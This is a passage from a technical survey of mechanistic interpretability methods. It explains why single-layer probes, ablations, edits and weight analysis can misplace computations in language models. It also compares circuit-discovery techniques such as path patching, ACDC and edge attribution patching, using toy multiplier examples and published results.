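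A fit to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers also changed the stream by similar amounts for 99.6% of tokens, and successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions. Averaging is more redundant than the scattered multiplication table, because each layer estimates the whole result instead of supplying a unique part. This redundancy would explain why models tolerate deletions so well.

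Liu and colleagues allow that groups of layers may have different roles, though they reject the idea that each extra layer adds a new level of abstraction. In Pythia-12b, one group seemed to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later group to extract "Seattle" from it. The groups would then form a multi-step circuit, with the layers inside each group working in parallel. The parallel part remains a hypothesis, because what an individual layer computes cannot be determined from their measurements of updates and losses.

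## Why tests of a single layer miss or misplace a computation

To find where a network performs a computation, researchers often test one layer at a time. They train a probe on the layer's activations, ablate the layer, edit its weights, or search those weights for a recognisable pattern. Each test gives every layer a score. When several layers share the computation, the layer with the best score may do only part of it, or none, so choosing that layer as the computation's location can be a mistake.

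### Probes

In the version of the toy multiplier that divides the work between two layers, the earlier layer adds (a + b)²/4 to the stream and the later one subtracts (a − b)²/4. A researcher could train linear probes on all 81 problems to predict the product from what each layer writes.

| What the probe reads | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Earlier layer's output | 0.96 |
| Later layer's output | 0.08 |
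| Both outputs | 1.00 |

The earlier layer only squares the sum, although these scores suggest that it does nearly all the multiplying. It therefore writes 56.25 for both 7 × 8 and 6 × 9, and its probe is off by about 4 on a typical problem. Its score is high because pairs of large digits have both large sums and large products. The later layer scores very low, but without it the network would get more than two thirds of the products wrong.

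Training one probe on both outputs fixes the test, but such a probe can combine values that the network itself never combines. In this example the network does combine them, because its final map takes the sum of the two outputs as input. In a trained network, the researcher would have to show that some later part uses the two outputs together.

Timing causes a different problem, because a value may be readable long before it affects the output, as the conversation partner's expertise was. The next layer may also erase a value before much else can use it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers wrote in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two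 such layers write vectors of equal length, the later one cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote.

This cancellation is a response to the earlier layer. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution to the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Among the directions in which a layer wrote most strongly, the next layer tended to cancel some almost completely and strengthen others by about half.

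Numbers were among the tokens with the most cancellations. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and that the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token 202 in 1,808,202, for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". A probe trained at that layer could then detect a feature that the next layer removes. They have not tested this explanation, but the cancellation itself is enough reason to distrust a reading from a single layer.

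A researcher can check whether the value is still readable one or two layers later, training a new probe for each layer in case the value has moved to another direction. Stronger claims still need an intervention, because a successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of the six-level scale that Shi and colleagues use to grade claims about features.

### Ablating one layer

In the toy multiplier, layer X multiplies and layer Y is the backup, so ablating one layer at a time missed the multiplication because Y took over when X was ablated. Ablating one layer at a time also misses the multiplication when both layers do it in a normal run. For example, X and Y might both compute 7 × 8 from the digits, with a later part passing on the larger of their two results.

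| Layers removed | Both multiply: X and Y write | Y is a backup: X and Y write | Answer in either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 and 56 | 56 and 0 | 56 |
| X | nothing and 56 | nothing and 56 | 56 |
| Y | 56 and nothing | 56 and nothing | 56 |
| X and Y | nothing | nothing | 0 |

Removing either layer alone does not change the answer, so each looks unimportant. Removing both shows that at least one is needed. But even the full set of ablations does not show how the computation is divided between the layers, because the two networks give the same answers in every row, even though they differ in what Y writes during a normal run.

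*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found such backups in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. The researchers measured performance as the right name's score minus the wrong name's score. Knocking out all three name movers reduced this difference by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name instead. Similarly, the model still did well when any one MLP after the first was knocked out, but it could not do the task when all of them were.

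The paper suggested that the cause was dropout, which switches off random units during training and so rewards networks that can cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred answer, with all other parts held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

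In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though we might expect removing a layer to also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the answer's score more than it normally did. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less once the attention layer that had promoted that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

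Which of these responses occurs determines whether an ablation correctly measures the part's normal effect. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3. If a backup supplied the other 0.7 after the ablation, the ablation understates what the head does in a normal run. If instead a later MLP always subtracts 0.7 in response to the head, the head's net contribution is 0.3, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it. Both cases occur in practice. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that normally lower the scores of names account for 39% of the repair after an ablation of GPT-2 Small's name movers. Other heads contribute little in a normal run and help only after the ablation.

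Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads on general text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost when they ablate the head. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later parts overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

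Layer normalisation causes some of this repair without any backup. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so rescaling the stream before the final map makes everything left in it slightly larger. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15 and the ablation shrinks the stream by 2%. Rescaling then raises what remains of the score by about 2%, or 0.3, which offsets most of the loss from a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Rescaling produced self-repair even for heads with no attention or MLP component after them.

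In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last MLP often made up for a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect, but the neurons responsible differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for this compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Researchers therefore cannot rely on one fixed list of backup neurons to ablate along with the head.

Several changes make ablation more reliable. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value. Researchers can find where the compensation comes from by recording what each later part writes before and after the ablation. They can also cut a single connection, as in the hand-over test.

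Another remedy is to remove parts in groups. *Interpretability in the Wild* tests whether a proposed circuit is complete by removing the same set of parts from the circuit and from the full model, then checking that both perform equally well. If the model has two circuits that can each do the task and the researcher has found only one, removing that one leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still succeeds. There are too many possible sets to try them all. The circuit for the name task matched the model when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all heads of one type, but a targeted search found sets whose removal produced a gap between the two as large as 87% of the model's original performance. The circuit was therefore incomplete, even though it achieved 87% of that performance on its own.

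Self-repair is usually only partial, which Rushing and Nanda argue limits how much it interferes with circuit discovery. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when an ablation shows only a fraction of their effect. But on a narrow task the repair can be almost complete, as it was for the name movers. Ablating one layer is therefore more reliable for showing that the layer matters than for showing that it doesn't.

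### Editing the layer that tracing points to

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing the layer found to store a fact is a good way to change that fact. It used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and located each one with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In the paper's example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original MLP outputs at one token in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

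They then edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on average tracing results. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, though it should have been positive if tracing shows where to edit. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

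This result calls for caution because ROME succeeded at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But the result also held for other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and for a measure of whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. Editing five layers at once, to match the five that tracing restored, did not strengthen the relationship between tracing and editing success. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite a noisy prompt. The last task, which closely resembles causal tracing, produced the clearest positive relationship, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance.

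In the toy network with a backup, an edit can fail in the layer that does the computation and succeed in another. Layer 2 multiplies the digits, and layer 3 adds whatever is missing from the product. Suppose we want the network to answer 54 to 7 × 8. If we edit layer 2 to write 54, layer 3 adds the missing 2 and the answer is still 56. If we edit layer 3 to subtract 2 on this problem, the answer becomes 54, although layer 3 does no multiplying in a normal run. Self-repair could have a similar effect on edits to facts in language models. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair with prompts from the same dataset, but neither study tests whether it explains the mismatch.

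Hase and colleagues offer a different explanation. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so, but an edit in another layer can override what they contribute. They note a problem with this explanation: later layers depend on earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Lad and colleagues' experiments reduce this problem for neighbouring layers, which can often be swapped without much harm. On either explanation, the tracing results may still be correct, because causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a normal run, while an edit shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer.

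Inferring a behaviour's location from a successful edit is also unsafe. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one case where editing seemed to give strong evidence for a location, optimised edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. A better test measures how much the best available edit at the proposed location outperforms the best available edits at random locations.

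### Reading structure from the weights

Researchers can study weights, unlike activations, without choosing prompts or interventions. They might look for an algorithm in the singular vectors of a weight matrix, which are the directions the matrix transforms most strongly, or in clusters of neurons with similar weights. But a layer's matrices describe how it reads from and writes to the residual stream, and the meaning of a direction in the stream depends on other layers.

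The virtual weights between two layers take this into account. If W_write holds the output weights of an earlier MLP's neurons and W_read the input weights of a later MLP's neurons, the virtual weights are

V = W_read · W_write

The entry in row i and column j is how much one unit of activity in the earlier neuron j adds directly to the input of the later neuron i.

The following three networks have the same virtual weights but different matrices. The earlier layer receives the digits a and b and writes to two stream coordinates, s and t. Neurons in the later layer square the sum and the difference of the digits.

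| Network | Earlier layer writes | Stream for 7 × 8 | Later layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | s = a, t = b | 7 and 8 | s + t and s − t |
| B | s = a + b, t = a − b | 15 and −1 | s and t |
| C | s = 2a + b, t = a + b | 22 and 15 | t and 2s − 3t |

In all three networks the later neurons receive 15 and −1, and everything after that point is identical. A search for the "sum and difference" pattern would find it in the later layer's read matrix in network A, in the earlier layer's write matrix in network B, and in neither matrix in network C. The product of the two matrices contains the pattern in all three. We can make countless such networks by changing the coordinates of the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes it to match. Fewer changes are possible if the network divides the stream by its length before each read. This would rule out network C but not network B, where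 every vector in the stream is longer than in network A by the same factor.

A bilinear layer, which multiplies pairs of values directly, does not avoid the problem. To output ab from the stream of network C, such a layer has to compute −s² + 3st − 2t². For 7 × 8 this gives −484 + 990 − 450 = 56. We can't recognize a product of two digits from the coefficients −1, 3 and −2 until we substitute what the earlier layer wrote. In general, if the layer computes xᵀMx from the stream x, and earlier parts with activity e wrote x = We, then the layer computes eᵀWᵀMWe, so the matrix to examine is WᵀMW rather than M. Two networks can also differ because their neurons sit in different layers, as in Bushnaq's scattering construction.

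Virtual weights describe only the direct route between two parts. We can't simply multiply the matrices along a route that passes through an MLP, because the MLP is nonlinear. Suppose the middle layer has two neurons, max(0, d) and max(0, −d), where d is the difference between the digits, and a later neuron adds their outputs. The later neuron receives the absolute value of d. If we ignore the nonlinearity and multiply the weights, the two routes contribute +1 and −1 and cancel to zero, as if the later neuron did not depend on d. The same cancellation affects the toy multiplier, which squares the difference with symmetrical pairs of neurons. For a particular input, we can keep only the active neurons and multiply the remaining weights, but the result applies only to inputs that activate the same neurons.

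Even for direct routes, the useful connection can be hard to see among the others. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to measure how strongly two matrices connect:

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The order of the two factors depends on whether vectors multiply from the left or the right. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied the score to pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

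The problem was that a head does many things at once. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix that describes what a head copies has 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Suppose two heads each have 64 equally strong components in random directions in a 768-dimensional stream. Their expected score is about 0.036. If one component of the earlier head writes exactly the direction that one component of the later head reads, the score rises only to about 0.039. If we compare just that component of the earlier head with the whole later head, the match raises the score from about 0.036 to 0.125.

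Merullo and colleagues separated the components with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of such parts. The connection between one component of a head in layer 8 and a name mover in layer 9 then scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. This head is one of several whose output signals which name the name mover should avoid. Removing the best-connected component from one of these heads usually weakened this signal by 7% to 14%. Replacing the head's output with different amounts of this component could switch which of the two names the name mover avoided, so the model does use the connection found in the weights.

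Starting from one known component, the researchers recovered much of the name-copying circuit without running the model. They also found a strong link to the name mover from another head in layer 8, which earlier studies of the circuit had not identified. Its role remains uncertain because interventions on it had small and inconsistent effects.

The method found connections that affect a later head's queries or values, but it missed the one tested connection that affects a later head's keys. The researchers also relied on existing knowledge of GPT-2 Small. In models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama 3, the match between two tokens depends on a rotation that changes with the distance between them. No single fixed matrix then describes where a head attends, so the score as defined cannot test connections that affect attention. The method also covers only links between attention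 heads. In the models described earlier, MLPs do most of the arithmetic, and their nonlinearities are harder to account for.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reads computations from the signs of MLP weights. In small networks trained on logical formulas, the researchers found that each feature has a code, a particular set of neurons that compute it. To compute "x₃ and x₆", for example, a network can give both inputs positive weights to the same few neurons, each of which activates only when both are present. The matching sign patterns show which inputs belong together, and the researchers used them to recover the whole formula for some networks.

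Almost all of these networks have one hidden layer, whose inputs have known meanings. In a deeper network, each later layer receives codes that the previous layer produced. Adler and colleagues therefore propose treating each weight matrix as a product, W = C · D, in which D decodes the features from the previous layer and C encodes them for the next computation. The signs of W mix the two codes, so the pattern may become visible only after the researcher has decoded the previous layer. They suggest decoding the layers in order, but they have so far tested this only on small extensions of the single-layer case, and the factorisation ignores nonlinearities and biases.

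## Tracing circuits by patching connections between layers

A score for each layer cannot show what one layer passes to another. Several circuit-discovery methods therefore test connections by changing what one part of the network receives from one other part and measuring the effect on the output.

### The component graph

These methods describe the network as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs of all layers, together with the embedding and the output. Every node has an edge to every later node, because the residual stream is a sum in which each earlier output is still a separate term:

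input to node v = the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes u

Researchers can therefore replace one term for one reader and leave it unchanged for all the others.

A circuit in this graph can contain nodes from any layers, so researchers don't have to assign a distributed computation to a single place. The edges also show how the layers work together. In a multi-step circuit, the earlier layer has an edge to the later one. In cross-layer superposition, both layers have edges to the output and the circuit needs no edge between them. If the later layer amplifies a result from the earlier layer, the earlier layer has edges to both the later layer and the output. Researchers can block what one layer passes directly to another by patching the edge between them, and an automated search can repeat that test for every pair of nodes.

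Even a small model has many pairs. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP. Each head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. If each of these three inputs gets its own edges, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports the same total, 32,491.

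A search also needs a task, which consists of clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a way to score the output. In the greater-than task, a clean prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 41. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, so almost any two-digit number would be correct. The score is the total probability of the numbers above 41 minus that of the other two-digit numbers.

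### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* used path patching to measure how one head, the sender, affects the output through chosen later nodes, the receivers. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the altered prompt and hold every other head at its original output. Save what the receivers compute in this run.
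3. Run it on the original prompt once more, insert the saved values at the receivers, let everything after them respond, and measure the change in the output.

This takes four forward passes. Holding the other heads fixed blocks the routes that pass through them, but the MLP outputs can still change in step 2. The measured connection between two heads therefore includes any effect that passes through the MLPs between them. This is a serious limitation for arithmetic, where a head may move an operand and the MLPs after it may do the calculation.

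Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. A network with two layers, f and g, computes y + f(y) + g(y + f(y)). This expression contains the input four times, once for each path, so they give each path its own copy:

y₀ + f(y₁) + g(y₂ + f(y₃))

To test the claim that g does not use what f wrote, they take y₃ from a different prompt and the other three copies from the original. A more ambitious hypothesis lists all the paths that matter. To test it, they feed a different prompt to all the other paths. If the output hardly changes, the listed paths are enough to produce it.

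They applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan" because "athan" followed "N" earlier. In the standard account, a head in an early layer marks "athan" as the token that follows "N", and a head in a later layer uses this mark to find and copy "athan". In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the induction heads on the loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and dropping paths from tokens further back, raised this to 48.6%.

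Researchers use path patching to test a hypothesis they already have. Searching over all paths is impractical because the number of paths can double with each component added to the network.

### Deleting edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which searches over edges. It measures changes in the output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The steps are:

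1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold.
2. Go to the output node and take one of its incoming edges. Replace what this edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the divergence from the full model's output rises by less than the threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat this for the node's other incoming edges, then for each earlier node in turn.

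The toy multiplier with a backup makes a useful test. Layer 1 copies the digits, layer 2 multiplies them, and layer 3 adds whatever is missing from the product. With 7 × 8 as the clean prompt and 7 × 6 as the corrupted one, ACDC would proceed like this:

| Edge tested | Answer after replacing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 → output | 56 | Delete |
| Layer 2 → output | 42 | Keep |
| Layer 1 → output | 56 | Delete |
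| Layer 2 → layer 3 | 56 | Delete |
| Layer 1 → layer 3 | 56 | Delete |
| Layer 1 → layer 2 | 42 | Keep |

The result is the route that the network uses in a normal run. Ablating all of layer 2 missed this route because the backup took over. When only the edge from layer 2 to the output is replaced, layer 3 still receives the correct 56, so the backup stays inactive and the error reaches the answer. Self-repair in real models is less tidy, but testing edges avoids at least this form of it.

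On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 edges at one setting. All of them belong to a reference circuit based on an earlier manual study, and they cover all five types of component in it. However, they make up only about a quarter of the circuit's 262 edges.

Other settings gave much worse results. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a search over all thresholds. It is 1 if the method separates reference edges perfectly from the rest and 0.5 for a random ranking. (The calculation here is pessimistic, so a score can fall below 0.5 without meaning much.) For greater-than, ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence but 0.461 with the task's own probability score, which produced the 68-edge circuit. For the name task, the two figures were 0.869 and 0.589. One reason is that a search can over-optimise a task score. Some small subgraphs gave the right name a margin of more than 15,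 compared with 4.11 for the full model, so they no longer described what the model does.

ACDC needs up to one forward pass per edge, each on a batch of prompts. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. A search for the name circuit took eight minutes on one A100 processor when the graph did not separate queries, keys and values. Larger searches took several hours. A graph with twice as many nodes has about four times as many edges, so the computation required rises quickly with model size.

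### Estimating all edges at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge from u to v the score

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. The score multiplies how much the message would change by how sensitive the loss is to that change. One backward pass supplies the gradients for every node, so scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

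This is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong when inputs are multiplied together. Suppose one edge carries both digits to a bilinear unit that outputs their product, and we estimate the change in that product directly. At 7 × 8, the product rises by 8 for each unit added to the first digit and by 7 for each unit added to the second. If the corrupted prompt is 7 × 6, only the second digit changes, by −2, and the estimate of −14 is exact. If the corrupted prompt is 2 × 3, both digits fall by 5 and the estimate is −40 − 35 = −75, but the true change is −50.

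Hanna and colleagues reduce such errors by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Their variant, EAP-IG, uses the score

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k from 1 to m

Here s and s′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, so the network runs on blends of the two. They use m = 5. If the digits in the example move evenly from 2 and 3 to 7 and 8, the average gradient is 6 for the first digit and 5 for the second, which gives an estimate of −55. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead keeps the next term of the approximation, a second-order correction. In this example, that term is (−5) × (−5) = 25, which changes the estimate from −75 to exactly −50.

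| Method | What one run gives | Cost for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Effect of one sender through chosen receivers | 4 forward passes |
| ACDC | A circuit for one threshold | Up to about 32,000 forward passes in GPT-2 Small |
| EAP | Scores for all edges | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with m = 5 | Scores for all edges | About 6 forward passes, 5 backward |

Averaging also fixes EAP's failure when the gradient at the clean prompt is zero. In that case, EAP scores the edge as irrelevant, even if replacing the whole activation would change the loss a great deal. This happens to every edge when the loss is the KL divergence from the unmodified model, because that divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Using KL divergence therefore requires EAP-IG rather than EAP.

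EAP matched the reference circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tested, even though its scores were poor estimates of the effects of real patching. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were about twice as large as the effects themselves. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the result.

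Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by behavioural faithfulness instead. They kept a circuit's edges at their clean values, gave all other edges their corrupted values, and scored the result so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model on corrupted prompts. On the greater-than task, EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits. The gap was at least 0.2 when the model had to name the country for a capital city. For verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet are"), EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. Many of the edges it chose started at heads with no inputs in the circuit. After the researchers removed these edges, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. EAP had scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP too low, and almost everything else depended on that edge.

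On the name task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching soon exceeded 0.8. For a model small enough to patch exhaustively, gradients are therefore better for shortlisting connections to patch than for replacing patching.

*MechRL* (2026) instead saves work by reusing what an agent learned in earlier searches. It uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to remove edges while preserving the model's behaviour. A single trained agent found faithful circuits for the twelve behaviours it was trained on and for new ones, without a fresh search for each.

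### Redundant routes

In the earlier example, layers X and Y both compute 7 × 8, and a later part, Z, passes on the larger result. Whether a search finds the edges from X and Y to Z depends on the direction of patching and on the corrupted prompt.

| Search | Corrupted prompt 7 × 6 | Corrupted prompt 7 × 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one edge in a clean run | Finds neither | Finds both |
| ACDC | Finds one | Finds both |
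| Restore one edge in a corrupted run | Finds both | Finds neither |

The network is the same in every cell of the table, but the effect of corrupting or restoring one edge depends on the corrupted input. With 7 × 6, corrupting one edge means Z receives 56 and 42 and outputs the larger, so the answer stays at 56. ACDC therefore deletes whichever edge it tests first, and the other then becomes essential. Restoring either edge in a run on 7 × 6 brings back 56. With 7 × 9, the corrupted value of 63 is larger than 56, so corrupting one edge changes the answer and restoring one edge can't correct it.

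In the 7 × 6 case, Z acts as an OR gate, whose output is 1 if at least one input is 1. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested a transformer built to compute 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), where x and y come from two heads that both output 1. ACDC found one of the two heads. A gradient-based method found neither, because the function is flat around x = y = 1.

Integrated gradients should find both heads. As x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises until they reach ½, then stays flat. With m = 5, two of the five points EAP-IG uses lie on the slope, so each head scores 0.4. This works because the blend changes both inputs at once, which no test of a single edge does.

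A researcher can also patch both by corrupting edges and by restoring them, then compare the results. Edges that show an effect only when restored may be redundant routes, and corrupting them together can confirm this. Without these checks, an ACDC circuit found by testing edges in one order is only one of several that would have passed.

### Intermediate results at earlier tokens

Most of these searches represent each head or MLP as one node for the whole prompt, so they add up its effects across all token positions. This is a problem for algorithms that store intermediate results at particular positions.

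The two-layer multiplier of Bai and colleagues is one of these. If layer 1's MLP multiplies the stored pairs of digits, then for 8331 × 5015 it leaves 15 at b₀ and 3 + 0 at b₂ (the units and hundreds digits of the second number), and layer 2 fetches both to produce the third digit from the right. A graph without positions has an edge from the MLP to the fetching head but does not show that the two values are at different positions. A researcher who saw only this edge could not tell whether the model stores the columns or does the whole calculation at once at the last token.

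The search may even discard the edge. If the corrupted prompt is 8231 × 5615, the value stored at b₀ falls from 15 to 10 and the value at b₂ rises from 3 to 9. The running value therefore rises from 19 to 20, which changes the answer digit from 9 to 0. The effects on the running value are −5 at b₀ and +6 at b₂, but a method that adds them before taking the absolute value gives the edge a score of 1. An unrelated edge with a steady effect of 2 would rank higher.

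The solution is to give each component a separate node at each position. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a search of this kind on sentences such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "she". The node with the most incoming connections was MLP 7 at the word "is", rather than at the name or at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. A graph without positions could not have shown where MLP 7 received these connections. In the Python task, ACDC ran without positions to save time, so it could not separate the two functions that one head has at different tokens.

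Treating each token position separately makes the graph much larger, and prompts of different lengths don't line up. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay and colleagues, 2025) extends edge attribution patching to distinguish positions, and groups tokens with the same role into spans, such as "the first operand", so a search can compare prompts of different lengths. Alignment is easier for digit-by-digit multiplication because every digit has a fixed position.

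### Several mechanisms in one node

Even with separate positions, a node may be too coarse. The toy multiplier uses some neurons to square the sum of the digits and others to square the difference, but both groups are inside one MLP. The component graph shows that this MLP turns digits into a product, but not how. In Llama 3 8B, an MLP may contain neurons for dozens of partial rules, and an edge into it could matter because of any of them.

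Nodes can be as small as single neurons, but this greatly increases the number of connections to test. Two MLPs with 10,000 neurons each have 100 million possible direct connections between them. Naganna and colleagues reduced the computation by scoring neurons rather than connections, in two stages. They used attribution patching to shortlist 2,000 neurons in each layer from layer 16 onwards, then patched each of these exactly and kept the best 200. This avoids exact tests of most neurons, but it misses any important neuron that the gradient estimate wrongly scores too low for the shortlist. Because the method doesn't score connections, it shows which neurons matter in each layer but not which of them feed one another.

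### Several mechanisms in one set of prompts

All these methods average their scores over a set of prompts and return one circuit. That makes sense only if the model handles all the prompts the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the model handles them differently.

They combined additions such as 10 + 50 with an unrelated task, in which the model reads which object is in each box and then answers a question about one box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the circuits' faithfulness on each task.

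| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is largely the addition circuit and the box circuit combined. Of its edges, 15% occur only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 28% in both. Its high faithfulness doesn't reveal this, and the mixed circuit looks at least as good as the separate ones.

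The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for instance with more names or a different word order, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another. Across three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in seven neither did. Circuits varied less for addition, where three of the five pairs worked both ways and the other two worked one way. In one of those two, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the reverse. The same caution applies to the circuits that Kisako and colleagues found with EAP-IG, since they used expressions that mixed operations.

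The proposed remedy is to group the prompts before searching. Each prompt gets its own list of edge scores, a clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar lists, and the usual search runs once per group. This separated different tasks perfectly. Within a task, it mostly separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, and in four of these pairs the new circuits clearly explained different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many variants there were. For multiplication, clustering could put 7 × 10 and 7 × 8 in different groups, but someone would have to test with new prompts whether the model really treats them differently.

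### Tests with known answers

Most of the recovery scores above compare a search's result with a circuit that people found by hand, but those circuits are unreliable references. The one for the name task has 1,041 edges and gives the right name a margin of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the model, so it is missing something. It probably also contains edges that don't matter.

Overlap with a reference circuit can also mislead. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country a capital belongs to with one for naming the category a word belongs to, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits shared 0.58 of the nodes that appeared in either one. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. A single overlap figure cannot account for both results. Some edges, such as the one from the embedding to the first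 MLP, matter far more than others.

Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known in advance and provides a more reliable standard to check against. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* ran ACDC on two such networks, one that reverses a list and one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The table compares ACDC's AUC on these networks with its AUC on GPT-2 Small.

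| Task | Edges replaced with zeros | Edges replaced with corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x (Tracr) | 1.000 | 0.679 |
| Reversing a list (Tracr) | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 Small) | 0.701 | 0.853 |
| Name task (GPT-2 Small) | 0.539 | 0.869 |

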